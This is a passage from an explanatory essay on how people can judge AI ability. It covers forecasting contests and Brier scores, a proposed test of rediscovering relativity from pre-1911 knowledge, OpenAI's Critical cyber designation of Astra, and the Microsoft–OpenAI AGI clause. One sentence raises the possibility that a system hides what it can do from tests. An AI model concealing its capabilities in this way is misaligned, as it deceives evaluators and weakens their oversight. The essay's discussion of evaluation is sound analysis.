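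Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying the event is certain gives an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster cannot expect a score lower than 0.21 on such events.

Luck is the main obstacle to recognising the better forecaster from results. If each event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A slightly worse forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22. Over 99 independent questions of this kind, the worse forecaster would get the better score about one time in seven.

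In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the best bots on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus reports that the bots' combined forecast scored −1.25 against the professionals' (zero means equal accuracy), with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals' lead was small enough to be due to chance, though nine of the ten individually beat every bot. In the previous comparison, in mid-2025, the bots had scored −20.

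Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner in Texas, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

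The cup shows that AI systems can compete with very good forecasters, but it is weaker evidence that they surpass the best. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions ran for only about four months. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the forecasting companies, says such wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

Profits are another result that anyone can read. The same Hindustan Times article mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Winning sixteen fair double-or-nothing bets in a row would turn $35 into more than that, and the chance of doing so is 1 in 65,536. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and a rival market, Polymarket, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If many of them gambled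 this boldly, luck alone would produce a few such fortunes. The developer may well have a very good system, but a judge would learn more from the results of everyone who tried something similar, or from a forecast of next year's profit.

Success on questions that resolve in months also may not carry over to other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. There is hardly any record for forecasts decades ahead, because nobody has had time to compile one.

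To avoid waiting for an outcome, researchers sometimes give a model a question that has already resolved and tell it to answer as if the question were still open. This test is fair only if the model really doesn't know what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that models cannot pretend not to know things, and cites an experiment that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models had to feign ignorance.

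### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of this sort for scientific discovery. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match humans across all kinds of thinking.

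The idea removes the wait from delayed recognition, because the judge already has the result and the candidate has never seen it. Einstein's contemporaries had to wait for some of the evidence. In November 1915 he showed that his theory explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, that had puzzled astronomers for decades. The theory also implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure from Newton's physics. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun, and their two main results were about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds. People who could not have derived the prediction could compare it with these measurements, as with Goldman's eclipse.

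*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, sets out a fuller procedure. The makers of a system hand over its design and training methods. An expert committee then picks a historical breakthrough without telling the makers in advance, so that they can't prepare the system for it. The committee gives the system only what was known before that breakthrough.

Removing later knowledge is hard, since a modern preface to an old book or one wrongly dated page could reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks in TypewriterLM and other models trained on historical text, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers first scored how well each model predicted a description of each event. The scores were generally consistent with the models' cutoff dates, but the researchers did not consider this enough to rule out leaks, so they also asked the models about each event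 directly. A right answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leaked text.

The test first requires models trained only on historical knowledge. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that researchers are investigating whether such models can retrace great discoveries.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a modern language model could not have come up with Einstein's assumptions, though it could plausibly work out their consequences if somebody supplied them. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, the company Hassabis runs, argues that Einstein had too little data to find the assumptions by spotting patterns, and could not deduce them because they were his starting points. Einstein had to leap to them, and Zahavy thinks language models lack a mechanism for such leaps.

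The 1911 cutoff makes the test a poor way to settle this. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and by 1911 he had published on it and predicted that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would have read that work. It would still face difficult mathematics, but Einstein would already have supplied part of the idea. An earlier cutoff would leave more for the system to discover but give it even less text to learn from.

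Failure would be hard to interpret because the surviving text from before 1911 is tiny compared with what modern systems train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training text to reason well about anything. The wording of the question matters too. "Find a theory of gravity in which space and time are curved" reveals much of the answer, while "discover something important" might lead to a different discovery that nobody on the committee had thought of.

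Success would be impressive, but it would not show that the system was superhuman, because a human had already made the same discovery. It would suggest that the system could make discoveries of that kind, which would give the judge a reason to take its next theory seriously. The judge would then have to test that theory as physicists tested Einstein's.

### Deciding before anyone knows

Companies and governments often cannot wait to see what an AI system does in use before judging its ability. If a system can break into well-protected computers, its makers would like to know before somebody uses it to do so. A system may also hide what it can do, so its test results give only a lower bound on its ability.

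OpenAI dealt with this in 2026 by acting on a possibility. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks under its safety rules. A system reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

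- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The company tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

A decision like this doesn't require anyone to recognise the ability. Suppose a dangerous system would cause £1 billion of damage, and precautions costing £20 million would prevent all of it. The precautions are worth taking if the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. The judge needs only enough evidence to put the chance above that figure. OpenAI published no such calculation, but "cannot rule out" is also a statement about whether the chance is high enough to justify precautions.

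The phrase also reflects the quality of the tests. If a candidate gets top marks on every test a judge has, the judge can rule out almost nothing, even if the candidate's true ability is modest. If companies don't make their tests harder as systems improve, they will have to either take precautions against every new system or start ignoring their own warnings.

OpenAI gathered more evidence over the next few weeks. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a widely used component of web browsers. Astra did much better than its predecessor on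 this test, and in the process used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser's safety barriers and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

An attack either gives control of the computer or it doesn't, so a judge can tell whether it worked without being able to find the flaws. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system implied success against "many" critical systems, which is another inference from a track record to new tasks. It was also assessing its own product against its own definition, so outsiders had to trust its account or wait for other people's tests.

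Microsoft and OpenAI once planned to have a panel make such a judgement. Their partnership had long included a clause under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make this definition precise enough for a contract. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its early investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

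Profit is far easier to measure than intelligence, but a poor proxy for it. A popular product of mediocre ability might earn $100 billion, while a superintelligence kept in a laboratory would earn nothing.

In October 2025 the companies chose a different method, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. That confirmation would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030.

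The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what evidence they would use. The experts could have compared the system's work with people's across a range of jobs without being as able as the system. But "most economically valuable work" covers law, nursing and plumbing, so somebody would have had to decide which jobs to count and how to weight them. Each company would have had a large financial interest in the answer.

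The arrangement appears to have lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to the models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention a panel, and the companies can verify the 2030 end date without an expert. Willison takes the wording to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".
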